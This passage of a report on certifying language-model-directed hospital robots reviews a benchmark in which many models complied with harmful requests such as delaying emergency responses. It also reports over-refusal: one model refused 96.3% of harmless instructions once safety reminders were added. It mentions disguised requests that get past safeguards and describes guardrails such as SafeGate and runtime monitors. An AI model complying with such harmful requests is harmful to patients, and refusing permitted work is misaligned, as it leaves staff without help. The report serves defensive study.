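| GPT | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 63.4% |
| Gemma | 64.4% |
| Llama | 80.7% |

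Newer models tended to do better, and the most recent ones tested date from April 2026, so current models may have lower rates. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. This difference matters because privacy rules may lead a hospital to run a model on its own computers, which usually means an open-weight one.

The models refused requests for theft and vandalism more reliably than requests to adjust a device or delay an emergency response. The latter can sound like ordinary clinical orders, and some might be proper if a doctor made them. Nakao and Takemoto do not describe giving the models any information about who was speaking, so part of the solution may be to identify the speaker, for example with a badge reader, rather than to improve the model.

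The defences studied helped little. Extra training on medical material reduced violations in only 7 of 14 models, no better than chance. When reminders to behave responsibly were added to the prompts of the 17 worst models, the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With these reminders, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

Refusals can also harm patients. Without the reminders, the 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. Within the Claude and Gemini families, the models with the fewest violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

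### From a written plan to a moving robot

The benchmark measures whether a model will comply with a harmful request, not how often a robot would hurt someone, because no robot moved in the tests and the researchers assumed that every valid command would work. In practice, a locked drawer could stop a robot from carrying out a plan to take another patient's medicine.

The violation rate also applies only to harmful requests, which may be rare. If a robot received 100 requests a day, one in 10,000 was harmful, and the model complied with half of the harmful ones, it would comply with a harmful request about once every 200 days. That could still be too often if the request involved a ventilator.

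In other ways, a real robot could be more dangerous than the benchmark suggests. The models received an accurate description of the room, but a robot has to work out from its sensors who is in which bed. If it misidentifies a patient, it could harm them while following a reasonable request, and the violation rate does not include such mistakes.

Nakao and Takemoto also started a new session for every instruction, so they did not test whether a model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation might accept it an hour later. Restarting the courier before each test run leaves the same gap. They also turned off extended reasoning for nearly all the models, so a robot that used it might respond differently.

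### How SafeGate checks a command

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) propose checking each command before the robot acts on it. Their system, SafeGate, authorises the command, refuses it or asks a person. It takes its general approach from ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, but does not apply the whole standard, so using SafeGate would not make a robot compliant.

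Suppose someone tells a robot to take hot soup to bed 4. SafeGate would handle this in six stages:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person receiving the soup. It considers physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences of an action that itself goes well. It might list a scald and note that it does not know whether the patient can hold a bowl.
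2. Software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people have written. The template for scalds might require a lid.
3. Fixed rules decide whether to authorise the command, ask a person or refuse.
4. If the rules authorise it, software combines the templates into a "task safety contract", and a planner writes a plan that should satisfy it.
5. A logic-checking program called Z3 helps to verify the plan step by step before the robot moves. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate refuses the command.
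6. A runtime monitor checks the contract as the robot works and halts it if anything violates the contract.

In the third stage, SafeGate refuses the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It prompts a person for input when it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, when no template covers a hazard, when critical information is missing, or when the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

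The contract contains three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold in every state s₀, s₁, …, s_L that a plan takes the robot through, abort conditions must not hold in any of those states, and guards must hold before particular actions. For the soup, "the lid is on" could be an invariant while the robot drives, and "the patient is awake" could be a guard on handing over the bowl.

### SafeGate's results and weak points

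Obi and colleagues compared the first three stages with four other systems on 230 written tasks. Two were ordinary language models with safety instructions. The other two were SELP, which derives constraints from the command, and RoboGuard, which writes safety rules to suit the context. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduced RoboGuard.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
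|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate gave the best combination of safety and usefulness on clear commands, but when commands were ambiguous, it did worst of the three systems that can ask a person questions. One ambiguous command was to fetch a bottle without saying what is in it. On a ward, a robot given that command could bring disinfectant instead of water.

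The perfect score on unsafe commands comes from 100 tasks. Even if these were a random sample of real commands, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. The tasks were synthetic, and the team also wrote the first version of the hazard library, so the library may suit these tasks better than it would suit those in a hospital.

SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues also tested the later stages on a real robot but report no success or failure rates.

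A more basic weakness is that the fixed rules apply only to problems that the language model detects. If the model fails to detect the scald or any other problem, no rule applies and SafeGate authorises the command.

The monitor also checks conditions before and after each action. If "drive to the ward" is one action that lasts 40 seconds, a patient could step out and be hit between two checks, so the robot still needs its protective field. After a violation, the monitor rejects every further action, which could leave the robot stuck in a fire doorway until staff move it.

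### Guardrails at more than one level

Kim and colleagues argue that no single check can cover every kind of failure. They propose a decision gate, which reviews the plan, and an action gate, which limits the robot's movements regardless of the plan. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. With both gates, the robot slows down, keeps 1.0 m from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m, and puts the pan down somewhere farther away. A courier robot carrying hot drinks could do the same on a ward.

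Kim and colleagues also want the checks to be independent of the model that makes the plan. Suppose a planner writes a dangerous plan once in 100 requests. A checker that independently missed one in 100 of those plans would let a dangerous plan through once in 10,000 requests. If the checker had the same weaknesses as the planner and missed half of the dangerous plans, it would let one through once in 200 requests. They acknowledge that independence is hard to ensure, because even models from different companies may have been trained on the same data.

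Checking also takes time. *LEASH* (2026) describes three gates, and in its early tests a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check. A task needed ten or more checks, which added over three minutes. The final design uses a model that only answers set questions with a score or a choice. The gate that screens the request keeps the earlier rounds, but the other two keep only the last five actions. They could miss the danger from a trolley that the robot left across a fire door six actions ago, unless the camera still showed it.

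In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's task may be safe in one room and dangerous in another, whereas chatbot makers can treat some requests as harmful everywhere. People can also get past a chatbot's safeguards by disguising a harmful request, and the danger is greater when the chatbot controls a robot. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the team recommends clearer written rules for the model, checks at several stages, and training on data about safety.

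Written rules are the easiest of these to add, and *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) reports that care-robot researchers commonly use them. The reminders in the health-attendant benchmark suggest that a few general sentences achieve little, though detailed rules for a particular ward might do better. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a model that writes new safety rules from what the robot's camera shows. Such a model could add a rule about an unmapped wet floor, but only if it recognised that the floor was wet.

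For a courier robot, a safety-rated scanner can do part of the action gate's job, and nothing said to the language model can override the scanner's stop. But the scanner can't detect that the robot is delivering the wrong medicine, so the plan needs its own check.

### The six-gate framework

*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots: from cyber-physical risk to safe clinical implementation*, published in *npj Health Systems* in 2026, presents a framework with similar aims. A foundation model is a large model trained for many uses, and language models are one kind. According to Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, the paper sets out six gates and recommends safety checks throughout a robot's life. SafeGate's six stages, by contrast, all deal with a single command.

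The paper treats encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs as mandatory. TUG's old server failed on authentication, and a language model would have made that failure worse by giving an intruder another way to direct the robot. The paper also recommends that testers try to mislead the model with text, images and sound, and that filters check the meaning of every kind of input. A filter that checked only speech would miss a misleading notice taped to a wall. Because the paper is a perspective article, it offers hospitals and robot makers a plan to try but no evidence that the plan works.

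### Whether any courier already works this way

Nurabot, a nursing robot from the Taiwanese company Foxconn, comes closest to being a hospital robot directed by a language model. Digital Watch's *Nurabot to assist nurses with routine tasks* reports that it delivers medicines and specimens and has been in testing at Taichung Veterans General Hospital since April 2025. Foxconn planned a commercial launch for early 2026. The robot uses Foxconn's own language model, FoxBrain, but DQIndia's *AI robotics, DTs, and MONAI* describes the model as handling speech and language, not as choosing the robot's actions. NVIDIA's *Foxconn Brings Physical AI to Smart Hospitals* also mentions conversation with staff and patients, but doesn't explain whether a spoken request can change the robot's route.

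According to 韩 (2026), in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！健麾信息加速布局“AI+医疗”*, the Shanghai company Jianhui uses a language model in its medicine-dispensing and equipment-maintenance software, and its delivery robots work in a Saudi hospital. The article does not connect the language model to the robots. Diligent Robotics describes a learned World Model in its Moxi 2.0 robot but mentions no language model that directs the robot.

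Manufacturers may not disclose all the software their robots run, and an update could add a language model to a delivery robot already in use. A hospital could require its supplier to notify it before a robot is able to change where it goes or what it carries in response to anything people say to it.

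## Ways to certify behaviour that depends on the past

Nobody can test a robot with every possible history, so certifying a robot with a memory requires an argument that also covers the untested ones. Engineers can set limits on the robot's actions that apply whatever it remembers, make its memory small enough to check completely, have the robot complete some checks as it runs, approve software changes in advance, or rely on records from robots in service. These methods prove different things, and a hospital delivery robot would probably need several of them.

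### Turning "safe" into claims someone can check

*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) divides certification into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim "the robot is safe" is too vague to test, so hazard analysis breaks it into claims that are specific enough to test.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) give a detailed hospital example in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. MammoBot is a research prototype with two robot arms that support patients who cannot hold the posture needed for a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. MammoBot does not drive along corridors, but many of its hazards depend on what happened a moment earlier.

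The team first worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to draw a diagram of the whole procedure. The procedure has eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They wrote 19 requirements from this diagram, then used two methods to look for hazards.

The first was Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). For each step, the team asked what would happen if it never happened, happened when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They rated each result as high, medium, low or an annoyance. Arms that move before the checks are complete are a high hazard, while arms that start late are an annoyance.

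The second was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe actions that can occur even when every part works. The team applied it to the people involved. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has settled, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. Some involved the system's memory. For example, after a restart, out-of-date information could make MammoBot misidentify which X-ray view it had reached. Stefanakos and colleagues tightened all 19 requirements and added eight more. The table pairs some of the results with similar claims for a courier robot.

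| What could go wrong with MammoBot | Requirement | Similar claim for a courier |
|---|---|---|
| The arms move before the patient has settled | Wait for a minimum period after any change of posture or interruption | After a contact, the robot stays still until a person releases it |
| The system resumes with out-of-date information | Check posture, path and readiness again after an interruption | After a restart, the robot drives slowly unless its near-miss record is intact |
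| A patient's saved preferences conflict with a safety limit | The limit always wins | Nothing the robot remembers or learns can raise its top speed |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Log the times of posture changes, interruptions, faults and confirmations | Log every change of speed cap and its cause |

The analysis also shows why a claim has to state the longest acceptable delay in responding to a fault. A brief sensor glitch could stop the arms needlessly, so the team recommends acting only on faults that persist over several readings. But waiting delays the response to a real fault, which they rate as a high hazard. If a courier's scanner took 20 readings a second and its software waited for five, the robot would travel another 0.25 m at 1.0 m/s.

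Stefanakos and colleagues based their analysis on a diagram and expert judgement, without observing the system in clinical use. They describe the requirements as inputs to later testing, not as proof of safety. The list also contains no claims about hazards the analysts did not think of.

### Fixed limits that ignore the past

A safety envelope is a set of fixed limits on speed, distance and force that apply regardless of what the rest of the software outputs. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler program, enforces these limits by checking the robot's actions and overriding any that would break one. SafeGate's last stage applies the same idea to plans from a language model.

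Desai and Ghosh (2018) built *SOTER*, a framework that switches between two controllers, and tested it on drones. An uncertified controller flies the drone efficiently, and a slower certified controller takes over when safety requires it. Engineers can then replace the efficient controller without proving that the new one is safe.

A control barrier function expresses such a limit mathematically. Suppose a person is a distance d from a courier moving at speed v. With the reaction time t and braking rate a used earlier, the gap the robot needs to stop for an adult approaching at 1.6 m/s is

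G(v) = v·t + v²/(2a) + 1.6·(t + v/a)

The barrier function is the spare distance:

h = d − G(v)

While h is positive, the robot can still stop in time. The monitor accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The spare distance may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero.

At 1.0 m/s the robot needs 2.88 m. If the person is 4 m away, the spare distance h is 1.12 m. With γ at 1 per second, h may shrink at no more than 1.12 m/s, but the robot and the person are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s, so the robot has to start braking at about 0.51 m/s². If h were zero, the robot would have to brake at about 0.90 m/s², still within its limit of 1.0 m/s². In this simplified model, which treats the reaction time as extra margin, full braking always makes h grow until the robot stops.

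These formulas use only the present distance and speed. A robot with ten recent near-misses must obey the same rule as a robot with none, so one proof covers every history. The proof shows that the robot will have stopped before the person reaches it, although the person can still walk into it afterwards. This would hold even if the near-miss software crashed or lost data.

The proof assumes that h starts positive. In the earlier blind-corner example, h is already −1.38 m when a person comes into view 1.5 m from a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, so the envelope has to slow the robot before it reaches the corner.

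Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested a more elaborate barrier function on a fixed industrial arm. It predicts the smallest distance between the arm and a person during a worst-case stop. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, the arm completed 789 laps of its task with their preferred barrier-function controller and 41 with a standard speed limiter.

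In real-world tests, however, the controller did not always keep the distance above the limit, because people sometimes approached too fast for the arm to reverse in time. It also failed to finish its calculation within 2 milliseconds in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and repeated its previous command each time. Most of these lapses are probably harmless, but a certifier would want proof that they are.

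A barrier function also relies on the sensors. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, who runs the company STATE16, describes a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop. Something blocks its view, so it can be sure of only 0.8 m of clear floor. If an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free, the robot will pass its own check and keep driving. Certification under ISO 13849-1 also requires the maker to put an upper limit on dangerous failures per hour, as *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) explains for camera-based systems. The maker of a courier robot can meet that requirement most easily with a safety-rated scanner.

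An envelope makes a robot work more slowly. If the courier stayed at 0.48 m/s everywhere because of blind corners, its journeys would take slightly more than twice as long.

A more serious problem is that stopping is not always safe. A robot that stops in the doorway of a resuscitation room obeys every speed and distance limit but delays the crash team. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby explains that monitors can enforce rules like "this bad thing never happens" but not "this good thing eventually happens". He describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because their tanks ran empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was generating the right pumping commands but could not send them.

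A rule that something must eventually happen becomes checkable when it has a deadline. For example, "the robot leaves the doorway eventually" becomes "the robot never stands in the doorway for more than 20 seconds". A monitor can detect when the deadline is near and call for help, but it may have no safe way to move the robot. *Planning to Stop* (2026) similarly notes that a braking plan guarantees a safe way to abandon a journey but is not enough to guarantee arrival.

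The monitor's response can also be worse than the problem. Rushby cites a 1997 American Airlines flight whose display system classified the aircraft's roll rate as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover from it. A courier robot that stops when its readings look implausible could stop just as staff start running, when unusual readings are most likely to be correct.

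### A few modes, all of them checked

The four-mode courier described earlier needed only 24 checks, one for each pair of mode and event. A computer can do these checks by formal verification, which proves that a program has a property in every possible state instead of testing a sample of states.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) applied this to a monitor for robots that work beside people. The robot has five modes: idle, automatic, collaborative, protective stop and emergency stop. At each moment, the monitor rates the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency, based on the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It then picks the mildest permitted response, from carrying on to an emergency stop.

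The policy has 16 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of four risk levels and four responses. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs, and the computer checked that the monitor never lets the robot carry on when the policy forbids it. The proofs apply directly to the code that runs, which avoids the mistakes engineers could introduce by proving a model correct and then writing the program separately.

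The proofs do not cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds. If somebody set the stopping threshold at 0.3 m for a robot that needs 0.8 m to stop, every proof would remain valid, but the robot could still hit people. The policy also permits an emergency stop at every risk level, wherever the robot is.

Rashid's monitor has no memory of its own. For the courier, the engineer would also have to prove rules about how one mode leads to another:

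- A restart never takes the robot from cautious mode to normal mode.
- The robot leaves "stopped until released" only when a member of staff releases it.
- No sequence of events traps the robot in a mode for ever.

One person could check these by hand in an afternoon, but a computer can repeat the check after every software change.

The robot should also show its current mode, for example with a coloured light and a word on its screen. A nurse could then report that the robot was in normal mode when it came round a corner too fast, and an engineer could test that mode.

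Using three fixed speed limits makes the response cruder than the smooth formula does. Suppose the courier drives at up to 0.4 m/s for ten minutes after a near-miss, then at up to 0.7 m/s for another 20 minutes, and then returns to 1.0 m/s. If it drove continuously at these limits, it would travel 720 m less than at 1.0 m/s throughout, which is twice the loss under the smooth formula. However, the tester would have only three driving speeds to check instead of a continuous range.

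*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the evidence they expect for autonomous inspection robots. They wanted the safety argument to cover every mode, including those for failures, and they wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI.

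That independence is also the weak point of checking modes. The proof covers only the memory that the modes control, but the robot's map, its obstacle timers and any learned planner may store much more. Problems can also arise between robots. *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration* (2026) considers a hospital robot whose battery runs low during a delivery, so a second robot has to take over. We cannot tell from a description of each robot whether the handover stays within the safety envelope. If the first robot was driving cautiously because of a spill, the second might arrive in normal mode, even though both had passed every check.

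### Finishing certification while the robot runs

Before a robot goes into service, a certifier has to consider every history it might have. Rushby therefore proposed moving part of certification to runtime, when only one of those histories has happened and a checker need consider only what the robot could do next from its present state. He limited this "just-in-time certification" to automated calculations and left human judgements to the design stage.

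Eder and colleagues extended the idea to robots that learn tasks by watching people. They argue that the learning process and each newly learned task need separate assurance, because the robot may carry out a task differently from the person who demonstrated it.

A robot can also check the assumptions behind its certificate. Rushby writes the argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, a robot with design S meets requirement R. One assumption for the courier is that it can brake at 1.0 m/s², and it can measure its braking whenever it stops. If it managed only 0.7 m/s² on a freshly mopped floor, its stopping distance from 1.0 m/s would grow from 0.80 m to 1.01 m, and it would have to slow down until the floor dried.

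Other assumptions are harder to check. In 2005 a sensor unit on a Boeing 777 restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart software assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then reacted violently to meaningless data. Rushby doubts that anyone could have monitored that assumption directly, because the unit would have had to identify which of its own parts had failed.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, put some of this into practice. According to Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, experts or an authorised body check the safety argument in advance and issue a certificate with several possible guarantees. Each guarantee depends on conditions that the machine tests with yes-or-no questions while it runs. Their example is a tractor that may have to work with implements from many manufacturers. A certificate for the courier might look like this:

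| Conditions at the moment | What the certificate allows |
|---|---|
| Scanner self-test passed, braking normal, near-miss record intact | Up to 1.0 m/s |
| Scanner self-test passed, but near-miss record missing | Up to 0.4 m/s |
| Scanner self-test failed | No driving; staff may push the robot |

This approach handles a lost memory well, because the robot can run at full speed only if it shows that the record is there. But it covers only conditions that somebody foresaw. *DEIS* (2021) describes performing the hazard analysis itself at runtime as "hardly conceivable" today. Schneider and colleagues also wrote that ConSerts were not yet mature enough, though *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) reports that its authors had been investigating and applying them for over ten years.

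A safety case can change during service too. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd and Heinemann attach measurements to individual claims and adjust the confidence in each claim as results arrive. With r good results and s bad ones, they calculate

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The paper's example is software that detects traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In service, confidence rises gradually during periods without a violation and drops as soon as one occurs. The drop is larger than ordinary probability theory would require, so that the safety case reacts quickly. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

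The method assumes that the periods are independent, which is doubtful for a robot with a memory. After a near-miss, the courier drives slowly for half an hour and will probably have no further incidents in that time. Those thirty clean minutes would raise confidence in the robot, though they provide no evidence about how it behaves at full speed. The safety case therefore needs to count periods separately for each mode.

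Keeping such a safety case up to date is also hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists an overload of incoming evidence, a lack of common standards and the difficulty of revising an argument automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that methods for updating safety cases at runtime generally make little use of the proofs from the design stage. A hospital also needs a named person who reads the result and can take the robot out of service, even at night, because recording a drop in confidence does not protect anyone unless someone acts on it.

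### Approving software changes in advance

None of these checks covers what happens when the maker replaces the software. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the risks they could create. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. Any other significant change needs a new review.

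The procedure does not cover ordinary couriers, but a hospital could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan might let the maker improve route planning, train the robot to recognise wheelchairs better, or lengthen the cautious period from 10 minutes to up to 20. Under the plan, the maker could not raise a speed cap, shorten a protective field or alter the restart rule without a new assessment. The plan would also help where European law leaves it unclear whether a planned monthly update needs another assessment.

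Such a plan shows that each update stayed within agreed limits and passed agreed tests. The limits have to restrict how far the robot's behaviour can change from that of the original robot. If the plan instead let each monthly update reduce the average passing distance by up to 2% compared with the previous version, every update could pass, but after two years a robot that once kept 1.0 m from people could keep only 0.62 m.

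The maker could test a new version by replaying old recordings to it, but the people in those recordings were reacting to the old version. If the new robot passes closer, a patient might step back or freeze, and the recordings would not include that reaction. A trial on one robot would help, but two weeks at 12 hours a day is only 168 hours, which is enough to catch gross mistakes but not rare ones. If nothing went wrong in that time, the maker could be 95% confident only that dangerous faults occur no more than about once every 56 hours.

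A plan can also go out of date when the hospital changes but the software does not. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), new conditions can invalidate the measurements behind one of a system's thresholds, even if they do not immediately make the system unsafe. If a ward for young adults became a ward for older people, the tests of how well the robot recognises people might no longer apply.

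### What field records can prove

Makers often cite the number of deliveries their robots have completed. The 3/n bound used earlier for TUG applies here. It comes from setting the chance of n independent deliveries without an injury, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%.

Diligent's Moxi robots have made 1.25 million deliveries. No public record establishes that these caused no injuries, but if they caused none, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 2.4 per million deliveries. If the robot used a particular mode in only 1% of deliveries, the bound for that mode would be based on 12,500 deliveries and would rise to 2.4 in ten thousand. If each near-miss also put the robot in that mode for three deliveries in a row, there would be only about 4,200 separate episodes, and the bound would be closer to 7 in ten thousand.

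Reliability per hour is even harder to show. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this, a fleet would need to run for about 3 million hours without one, which would take 100 robots working 12 hours a day nearly seven years.

| Evidence needed for fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours | Time for 100 robots at 12 hours a day |
|---|---|
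| No failures | 6.8 years |
| One failure | 10.8 years |
| No failures in a mode the robots use 1% of the time | 685 years |

Someone would also have to detect every failure. A scanner fault causes no injury if nobody is in front of the robot, so an injury count would miss it. The fleet would have to run regular self-tests and record the results.

A learned update makes the count of operating hours weaker evidence because the earlier hours were run on different software. If the maker changed the stopping software every month, each version would run for only about 36,500 hours. Even with no failures, those hours could show only that the failure rate was below about one in 12,000 hours, which is within performance level a. The maker could carry over the earlier hours if it proved that the update could not affect stopping.

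The number of trials is also weaker evidence when the trials depend on each other. A robot that makes 50,000 deliveries along the same wide, straight corridor tests fewer than 50,000 different situations. Some dangers come from the building, such as a blind corner beside a physiotherapy room. If 1.25 million deliveries came from 25 hospitals and none had such a corner, the sample size for this danger would be 25, and up to about 11% of similar hospitals could still have one, at 95% confidence.

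Rushby considers it infeasible to measure or predict software failure rates accurately below about one in 1,000. Records from a large fleet can establish lower rates for common events, but only after patients have spent years around the robots. Field records are more useful for finding wrong assumptions. Near-misses are much more frequent than injuries, so a hospital could learn within weeks that people approach one corner faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

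### A certification file for the cautious courier

The courier that slows down after a near-miss is simple enough to certify with a short file. Its maker could replace the smooth formula with four modes: normal (up to 1.0 m/s), cautious (0.4 m/s for ten minutes), recovering (0.7 m/s for 20 minutes) and stopped until released. A near-miss in any driving mode would start or restart the ten minutes in cautious mode.

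| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Recorded state | The current mode and the minutes left in it. No other memory may affect the speed cap or the stop |
| Restart rule | Resume the saved mode and countdown. If the record is missing or damaged, start a full ten minutes in cautious mode |
| Tests per mode | All 24 pairs of mode and event, then stopping tests at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 m/s |
| Envelope | A separate safety system limits speed and triggers the stop, whatever the mode |
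| Log | Each mode change, with its time, place, cause and software version |
| Triggers for reassessment | Events that reopen particular claims |

**Recorded state.** After a near-miss, the robot saves a countdown instead of the time of the event, so a wrong clock cannot produce an impossible speed. The countdown pauses while the power is off. A robot switched off for the night may therefore drive slowly for a few minutes the next morning, which is acceptable because it keeps the rule simple.

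If the robot must stay stopped until it is released, a restart must not release it. The tester should cut the power during each mode change, because the interruption could leave a saved record that is half old and half new. The software must recognise such a record as damaged.

**Tests per mode.** The tester loads the robot fully, wets the floor and sends the robot towards a dummy that approaches at 1.6 m/s. The protective field must reach at least 1.32 m when the robot travels at 0.4 m/s, 2.06 m at 0.7 m/s and 2.88 m at 1.0 m/s, plus allowances for measurement error and worn brakes. Sixty runs without a failure at each speed would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails in fewer than 5% of such encounters. At two minutes a run, all 180 would take six hours. The tester should also use a dummy lying on the floor. The file also includes the calculated performance level.

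The safety system chooses the protective field from the robot's measured speed, not from its mode. It limits the robot to 0.48 m/s unless a beacon confirms that the corridor ahead has no blind corner. The file also requires the robot to call for help if it has blocked a fire door or a marked emergency route for 20 seconds. Staff can release its brakes and push it away, and the hospital should time how long this takes when the robot is carrying its heaviest load.

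A near-miss can affect the robot's speed for 30 minutes, so the recorder has to keep at least the last 30 minutes of data. Laser scans for that period take up about 72 MB. The log of mode changes is far smaller, and the hospital can keep it for the robot's whole life.

**Triggers for reassessment.** Each trigger should reopen only the claims that depend on it:

- If measured braking falls below 1.0 m/s², the maker reviews the stopping distances.
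- If the robot gets a new route, the hospital measures the sight distances along it.
- If an update touches the mode software, the maker repeats the 24 checks.
- If the robot touches a person, it stays out of service until someone has examined the log.
- If near-misses rise by half, the hospital and the maker look for the cause.

The last trigger needs a large enough baseline. On a ward that averages 40 near-misses a month, 60 or more would occur by chance in well under 1% of months, if near-misses are independent. On a ward that averages four, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in five, so the hospital should count over a longer period.

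The maker can sign most of this file, but the hospital has to sign the parts about its own building and patients. Only the hospital can confirm how far people can see at each corner, how wet the floor gets, and whether anyone on the ward is likely to run.
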